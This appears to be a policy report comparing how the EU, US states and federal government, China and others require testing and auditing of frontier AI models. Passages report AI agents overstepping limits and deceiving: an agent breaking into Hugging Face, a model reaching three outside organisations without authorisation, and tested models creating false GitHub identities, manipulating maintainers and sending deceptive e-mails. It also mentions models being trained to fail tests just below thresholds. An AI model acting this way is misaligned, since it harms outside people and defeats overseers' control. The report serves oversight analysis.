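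For the first year, the European Commission could only talk to developers about compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order changes and have a model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The AI Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* But the Commission describes informal technical talks as its "first tool of choice".

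The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission was asking how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

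The hardest legal question so far is whether the EU AI Act covers accidents during testing. These accidents include OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in and a case from the same summer in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, and that, according to lawyers, the act's research exemption covers testing. The Commission could answer that the risks developers must assess under Article 55 include those that arise from a model's development.

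By November the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same newsletter summarises an open letter to the national leaders in the European Council from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They urge the leaders to ensure the rules are fully enforced, so that the Commission's questions can lead to model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They argue that the act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU should be able to check. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the end of July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

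South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes a duty similar to Article 55 but gives far less detail about testing. Developers of systems above the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They submit the results to the science ministry. The act leaves the specifics to the ministry and does not itself list dangers to test for or set a pass mark.

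### Frameworks that companies write themselves

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses. The framework must also explain how the developer chooses safeguards based on the results, how it reviews the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

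The act does not name a benchmark or require red-teaming. It does not specify how many tasks a test should contain, how long a test should last or how hard testers should work to draw out the model's abilities. It requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties, but the company could arguably answer that it seldom uses them.

Under SB 53, the framework has to cover only catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not include mass manipulation, which is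 one of Europe's four compulsory risks.

The company must then follow its framework. If it commits to running 200 hacking tasks before every release and runs only 50, it has broken the law. It may change the framework but must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine in Europe would be $600 million.

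New York's RAISE Act was closer to a testing mandate when the legislature first passed it in June 2025. That version would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act follows California's approach instead. Illinois's SB 315 has the same basic design but adds an outside audit.

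### The case for trusting companies, and against it

The best defence of this approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It argues that AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and makes them disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The report says that SB 53 should not be the last word and that California should build up its capacity for evaluation. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California emergency office that receives reports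 under the act.

Companies set their own testing standards, and the law makes their specific promises binding, which gives them a reason not to make any. Suppose one developer promises to run 200 hacking tasks, fine-tune the model to remove refusals, and hold a safety review if the model solves more than 20 per cent of the tasks. A competitor promises only "appropriate cyber testing". The attorney general can hold the first company to several promises but the second to almost none, so the vaguer wording is legally safer.

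Publication is a partial remedy because researchers, journalists and customers can compare the two frameworks, and a legislature that sees one good framework among several vague ones knows what to require next. This is better than having no law, but it works slowly, and verification is still the weaker half of "trust but verify". SB 53 does not give any California agency the right to test a model, so the state depends on documents, whistleblowers and lawsuits.

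The same objection applies to the European Code, but less strongly. Signatories also choose their own thresholds, but they must use serious elicitation in their tests and cover all four named risks.

### China's pass mark

China's Interim Measures require services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Providers apply through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The technical requirements for the assessment first appeared in a 2024 document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes a later draft as supporting the Interim Measures by making them more specific and practical.

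The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" prefix means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory. But it exists partly to support filing, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, harm to individual rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice. The main tests are:

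| Object of the test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items of each type checked by people and 10% by software | 96% and 98% acceptable |

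The main question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the rest. The provider must update all three banks at least monthly. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly. A service that misses any of these pass marks does not comply. The provider must assess the model again after an important update.

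The questions that a model should not refuse cover China's political system, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. The model has to answer them, and another part of the test checks that its answers are acceptable, so a developer cannot make its chatbot safe by having it refuse to discuss China. Neither Europe nor the American states limit refusals.

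With a fixed test, small companies know what they have to do, officials can repeat the test, and scores can be compared across services. The test also takes little staff time. At two minutes per answer, one person could check the 1,600 sampled answers that need human review in about 53 hours.

The pass mark covers the whole sample, however, so good results on some risks can hide a complete failure on another. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum 20 on privacy, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them, and a model that fails them all will lose about one percentage point. An average makes some sense for rude or biased answers, which each do limited harm, but much less for a rare answer that could kill people.

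Developers could also end up training the model to the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but its instructions for building the main bank do not require the final test to use questions that are new to the model. The European Code treats overlap between training and test questions as a flaw in the evaluation.

In an introduction to its translation of the standard, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China.

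### Help with cyberattacks under the three systems

Suppose a developer is about to release a coding model that all three systems cover, and a criminal gang might use it to shut down hospitals.

Under the European Code, the developer must consider this possibility, because cyber offence is one of the four named risks and includes making attacks easier for malicious people. The developer writes the hospital scenario and lists what the gang would have: some skill, ordinary hacking tools, a few weeks and perhaps a way round the model's refusals. Its testers need at least the same. The model might complete 6 of 100 simulated attacks with plain prompts and refusals switched on, but 45 when testers use tools, repeated attempts and a version that does not refuse. If the company's upper tier begins at 40, a score of 45 means that the release depends on the safeguards, so the testers have to attack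 those as well. Outside evaluators run their own tests, and the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This process would probably reveal the model's ability to carry out attacks, but it could still end in a bad release if the company had set its upper tier to begin at 70.

California's law, read literally, does not require a developer to test whether its model could help a gang carry out cyberattacks on hospitals. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but in this case people choose the hospitals and direct the work while the model assists them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have covered cyber abilities more broadly in their frameworks, and a company must keep such promises once it has published them. But a developer that limited its framework to autonomous attacks would have a good argument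 that it had complied. When testing for those attacks, it could choose the test tasks, decide whether to give the model tools, and set the score that counts as dangerous.

None of the 31 risks listed in China's standard mentions help with cyberattacks. A developer could include a request for ransomware under "other content prohibited by laws", and a careful one probably would. The model would pass that question by refusing. The prescribed question test would not reveal whether the model would still help after a jailbreak, or whether it could break into a hospital network by itself when given the right tools. The standard's instruction that providers watch for malicious inputs protects the service from attackers, but it does not protect hospitals from people who use the service to attack them.

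The rules apply differently when a model attacks without being asked to, as when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. California's definition includes attacks without human oversight, but a company has to plan only for incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties, and most break-ins fall far below those thresholds. The European Code covers this behaviour under loss of control, regardless of how much harm the incident causes. The Chinese sampling method does not cover such attacks, because it grades answers to questions, and an agent can do damage without answering any.

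## Government testing before release

Governments also test AI models themselves, sometimes before public release. Britain and the United States each set up an institute for this in 2023 and renamed it in 2025, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. The institutes are now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, so both depend on agreements with developers.

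### From agreement to findings

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Under these new agreements, CAISI evaluates models before release, assesses them again afterwards and does related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

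Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part. Classified testing is the best argument for having the state do some of the work, because a company can hire good biologists and hackers but can't easily show them secret intelligence about how a hostile government attacks power grids.

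NIST has not announced a standard length for these tests. When they end, CAISI shares its findings with the developer, which decides how to respond. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements". The agreement gives CAISI no power to stop a release, even if it finds a serious weakness.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The public learned little about most of them. In June administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

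The British institute works in much the same way. It is part of the government's science department, has no statutory right of access to models, and tests them before and after release.

### Two tests with published results

In December 2024 the two institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. The American institute used 40 publicly available hacking challenges, of which o1 solved 18 (45 per cent) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 per cent). The British institute used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. On those it graded as suitable for a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36 per cent and the best comparison model 46 per cent.

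In the American tests, o1 did better than every model it was compared with, but in the British tests it did worse than at least one. Both results may be correct, because the challenges differed and each institute built its own software for letting the model run commands and read their output. Still, an official who read only the American results would have had a different impression of how o1 compared with its rivals than one who read only the British results.

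In July 2026, the British institute ran cybersecurity evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the companies had already released. It gave both models internet access and turned off key safety filters. The models unexpectedly took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. They created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, manipulated the maintainers of real software projects, and sent deceptive e-mails.

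Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts are weak evidence about which model is more dangerous, because the institute traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, and a model that persists with one bad idea can take many actions. The researchers do not fully understand why the models moved from test targets to real ones. They are now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

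Giving government testers access to a model without its safeguards makes the tests informative but also hazardous. The hazard is harder to manage when the model is unreleased, because the people who could be harmed do not know that it exists.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than a month after CAISI made its agreements. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to build a second testing system, focused on cyber abilities and led by the national security agencies.

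Its first part is the classified benchmark that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to designate "covered frontier models". In the text that the White House published, the Commerce Department, through NIST, is consulted on the system's design but is not among the bodies that the NSA director must consult about a designation. The government's most experienced testers of commercial models therefore have no guaranteed say in which models are covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that foreign developers may also face objections from their own governments to handing a model to an American intelligence agency.

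The second part is a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's secrets. Finally, it can work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

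The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often described them as a review before public release. If a developer wanted a group of banks and power companies to have its model on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 1 September. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves or require a public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that a model could in theory stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely. It also recounts reports that officials first planned on 90 days and cut the period to win over a sceptical industry.

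The order also does not specify what officials should do during the 30 days or what happens if they find something alarming. On paper, a developer that takes part agrees only to let the government examine its model.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that "nothing in this section" authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This limits what agencies can do under section 3, but it does not remove powers they have from elsewhere, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves the authority that other laws give them. The Commerce Department already had one such power, over exports.

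### From June to August

On 12 June the department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, Fortune, 2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, since American export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

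Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government first let only approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned the next day. Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Fortune by Bove, 2026). His explanation gives other developers little guidance on what to avoid. Anthropic then proposed to give government evaluators more access before release and to lend them technical staff, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

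OpenAI had been about to launch GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. Less than two weeks later, the administration cleared a broad launch.

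All of this happened before the voluntary framework existed. Officials finished the framework at the start of August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. They went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, assessed it in Lawfare.

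Everything publicly known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. If so, it does not cover the Chinese releases that most worry U.S. officials, and American companies could avoid review by publishing their models' weights.

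During the review, the model would reportedly sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own employees would have only limited access. This arrangement would matter more than the other reported details because a company could not fully use its best unreleased model internally while the government examined it. California's law, by comparison, requires only that the developer assess and report the risks of internal use.

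### Licensing under another name

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the United States now has such a system for frontier models. He concedes that no single step created it. But the government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and it has shown that it can hurt a company that displeases it. After seeing Anthropic lose its two best products on 12 June, OpenAI agreed two weeks later to a request to limit its own.

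Conner worries most about abuse. With no public rules, he writes, an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while allowing a rival's. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He proposes a statute that would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and a possible override by Congress.

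The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, told Politico that the process was "opaque, almost vibes-based".

The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary, and the law partly supports this. The order invokes no statute that would let officials demand a model, and it does not penalise a developer that declines to take part. OpenAI described the limit on GPT-5.6 as a response to a request. The White House has kept to voluntary terms since then. In December, six companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

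Conner is right about June. For about two weeks, GPT-5.6 reached only customers whom officials had approved, which is how a licence works. His case is weaker as a description of a settled system. The export controls applied to models that Anthropic had already released, the government lifted them after 18 days, and two episodes under improvised procedures do not show how every model has been treated since August. Even so, a company that knows the Commerce Department can shut down its main product overnight will probably treat the next request as an instruction.

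An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a set date and appeal a refusal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, finds none of these protections in the American process for reviewing AI models before release. She proposes a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless the government names a legal power to stop the release and explains why.

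Big developers may not mind the present system. The Just Security article argues that loose executive discretion suits firms with good access to the White House, because they help write the rules and can become "trusted partners". Smaller companies have to guess what the rules require. Nolan's source said that only a few firms were there when officials presented the framework.

### The case for secrecy

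There are good reasons to classify some of this. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models on the questions, or train them to fail just enough to stay below the threshold. Criminals could use detailed results to learn which models were best at breaking into each kind of system. The same thinking lay behind the slow release of GPT-5.6. TechSpot relays a report that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to find the threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

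These reasons apply to the test questions, the exact threshold and the technical findings, but not obviously to the framework, which sets out procedures and which the order did not classify. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official defended withholding the framework by saying the government need not broadcast things "just because things are unclassified". That explains why the administration may keep the document private, but not what harm publishing it would do.

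De Mooy accepts that governments may review dangerous technology before release and keep their methods secret. She cites export controls on encryption, which for decades set public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Companies could therefore check their own products against the thresholds. For AI, she wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the time limits, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and the outcomes.

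The comparison with encryption is imperfect because hacking skill has no simple unit like the bit. A public description such as "finds and exploits unknown flaws in common software without human help" would be vaguer than a key length, but it would still let a developer predict months ahead that the government was likely to take an interest.

### Europe's right to test

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office the power to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, a power that neither CAISI nor the British institute has. The office may do so when the documents it has demanded from a developer are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel.

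Before demanding access, the office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The demand must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

| Tester | Basis for access | Timing | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with the developer | Before or after release | None |
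| CAISI | Agreement with the developer | Before or after release | None |
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None in the order |
| EU AI Office | Article 92 | When documents are insufficient or the office is investigating systemic risk | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Article 92 lets the office investigate models but does not give it access to every new one before launch. A developer that has done its own evaluations can release a frontier model in Europe without any official having tested it. The voluntary American and British tests can therefore come earlier than the compulsory European one. The advantage of the European process is that a company knows in advance what officials may ask for and can challenge their decisions in court. The questions the Commission sent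 to OpenAI and Anthropic this year are the natural step before an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission's small evaluation unit would struggle to run many of these evaluations at once.

### Testing the same model in several countries

Eleven jurisdictions now have an institute or similar body that tests advanced models, according to the *Five-step roadmap* essay. Ten governments work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name about a year later.

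The members run joint exercises, mainly to find out whether their methods give consistent results. In the first, in 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and how often it invented facts not in a text it had been given. The model was open-weight, so they did not have to negotiate for access.

The members learned more about reproducibility from the second exercise, in early 2025. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A language model and human reviewers both graded the answers. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the automated grader's reliability also varied by language. The members concluded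 that they needed translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the automated grader and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers.

Grading rules can change a test result substantially. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to harmful requests. In 50 it helps fully, and in another 60 it gives some useful detail before refusing. A laboratory that counts only full help as a failure would report a failure rate of 5 per cent, while one that counts any useful detail would report 11 per cent.

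A third exercise, later in 2025, turned to AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. The participants deliberately focused more on problems of method than on the scores. When an agent works through a long task, laboratories' tests can differ in more ways, such as how many steps the agent may take, how many attempts it gets and which tools it has. South Korea and Singapore have since jointly tested whether agents leak data.

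The laboratories also need access to closed models, and American policy could prevent it. The June controls, read literally, barred all foreign nationals, including the British government's testers, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The UK institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, after the American government had lifted the controls. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the August framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios also could not establish whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner.

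## Independent evaluators and auditors

Instead of testing models itself, a government can require developers to bring in outsiders. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to do this when it passed a law requiring yearly audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Massachusetts Senate voted for a stricter system the same month.

People debating these laws often use "audit" for two different jobs, checking a developer's compliance and testing its model. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run 200 hacking tasks before each release, and to hold a safety review if the model solves more than 20 per cent of them. An auditor checking compliance finds a score of 15 per cent in the test log and confirms that no review was due. An evaluator testing the model gives it better tools and finds that it solves 55 per cent. Both findings can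 be correct, because the company has kept its promise even though the model is dangerous.

Compliance audits and model evaluations also need different people. Compliance auditors read records, interview managers and check who had the authority to stop a release. Evaluators have to know how to bring out a model's full capabilities, and they need enough knowledge of biology or network security to recognise a dangerous answer.

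### What makes an assessor independent

Whichever job an assessor does, its independence depends largely on who pays it, who chooses it, what access it gets, who controls publication, and who is liable if something goes wrong.

Banning payment that depends on good results removes the most direct financial pressure on auditors. But an auditor that earns $3 million a year from one developer might still lose that income if it writes a harsh report. Letting developers choose their own assessors adds to this pressure, because a developer can pick a different one the next year.

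Access determines what an assessor can find. An assessor that can use only the public chatbot cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter, and one that sees only documents cannot tell whether the tests were any good. If the developer controls publication, it can withhold a finding or redact the most important passage. An assessor will write cautiously if the developer could sue it for publishing, and it has less reason to look hard if it is never liable for missing a danger.

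### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes "large" later has 90 days before the duty applies.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Section 10 covers the safety framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risks from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, so the act, read literally, does not require the auditor to check whether the developer reported its incidents on time. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), however, describes the audit as covering the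 whole act.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, and it does not expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer consulting services. The report must disclose conflicts of interest among the audit staff.

Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who know about frontier model safety. No state body approves them, and the act does not require accreditation.

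Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid them to take notes or copies and require them to read everything on its premises. The act does not mention access to the model, so an auditor who wanted to run the model would have to argue that this was necessary for checking compliance.

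Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials can ask for the report, but the developer can still redact it on the same grounds. Another section exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation.

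A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but failing to follow the framework is. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. The act has no penalty for an auditor that does bad work.

It also gives no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could hire its first auditor in December 2028, receive the report the following March and publish it in April 2029, almost three years after the governor signed the law.

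### The Massachusetts evaluation

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, separates auditing from evaluation. It would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers would also have to hire outsiders to evaluate their models for each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days.

The evaluators would not be bound by the developer's framework and would form their own view of the model's abilities, its safeguards and the ways it could cause a disaster. They would also assess how far the model could automate AI research, review the developer's latest risk report and state whether they disagree with it. That report must cover unreleased models used internally if they are materially more capable than any model the developer has released.

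Developers would publish a risk report at least every 180 days and engage an evaluator within 30 days of each one. A company that reported only every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year, because it would have to add one between reports to stay within the 120-day limit, while a company that reported every 120 days would need only three.

The Massachusetts text is stricter than Illinois's on most of the five questions, though the developer would still choose the evaluator. The attorney general would look for public or pooled money to pay evaluators, and the developer could pay them only if no other funding had been set up. Before accepting a job, an evaluator would certify its independence in writing to the attorney general and list its funding and its other recent work for the developer. It would have access to the developer's most capable frontier models and could question staff.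 It would publish its own report, with redactions only on the permitted grounds.

OpenAI opposes the provision and Anthropic supports it. In *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compares the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The comparison makes the Illinois audit sound more thorough than it is, because a car inspector tests the car itself, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its own procedures.

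OpenAI also argues that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. But the amendment does not make a release wait for an evaluation, and the state could not use the findings to halt development, as Ryan reports. A developer could release a model the day after one evaluation and sell it for almost four months before the next. OpenAI's argument about duplication is better. In letters to lawmakers, it warned of "fragmented oversight" and asked for a rule like Illinois's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. If ten states each required several evaluations a year, the same few experts would spend much of their time repeating the same work.

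The provision may never become law. The House passed its version of the bill without any rules on frontier AI, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). They had not reached one by 3 December. If the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027, the bill expires with the session.

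### California and Virginia

California has started with the assessors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, and neither makes a developer hire anyone.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them charge the developer market rates but not fees that depend on the result, and requires them to be free of the developer's control. The agency can withdraw a designation for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help write the rules for its own auditors.

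From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help design a pathogen is probably not conducting a covered audit. But California's SB 53 makes a developer's published promises binding, so an outsider who tests filters promised in a developer's framework may have to register.

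AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rules are more specific than those in Illinois. Auditors cannot examine systems they helped build, and they cannot negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Anyone who held a relevant post at the client in the past 12 months cannot work on the audit. The auditor must list what it did not assess and which evidence it could not get. But the report goes to the client, and nobody has to publish it.

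Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Legislators could have a bill in early 2027.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators assess each new model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first covers models at least as safe as an established reference model. The second covers developers that search early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find none. They must then justify the lack of external evaluators in their report to the AI Office.

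The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it could weaken the rule. A developer that offers low fees, little time and a restrictive contract may get no good applicants. The AI Office would need to see the terms offered, as well as the dates of the call, to judge whether the search was genuine.

Australia also has a proposal for mandatory evaluations. According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law already requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. The law's duties depend on the system's risk rather than the size of the underlying model.

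| | Illinois | Massachusetts bill | California AB 1405 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Compliance audit | Model evaluation, plus a separate audit | Compliance audit, if a client wants one | Model evaluation |
| Who pays | Developer | Public or pooled funds if available, otherwise developer | Client | Usually the developer |
| Who chooses | Developer | Developer | Client | Developer |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials and the most capable models | No right of access | Adequate access to the model |
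| Publication | Developer, redacted | Evaluator, redacted | None required | Developer reports to the AI Office |
| Who answers for failures | Developer, for skipping the audit or breaking its framework | Developer; the state cannot halt development | Auditor, who can lose its registration | Developer, under the AI Act |

### The bills in Congress

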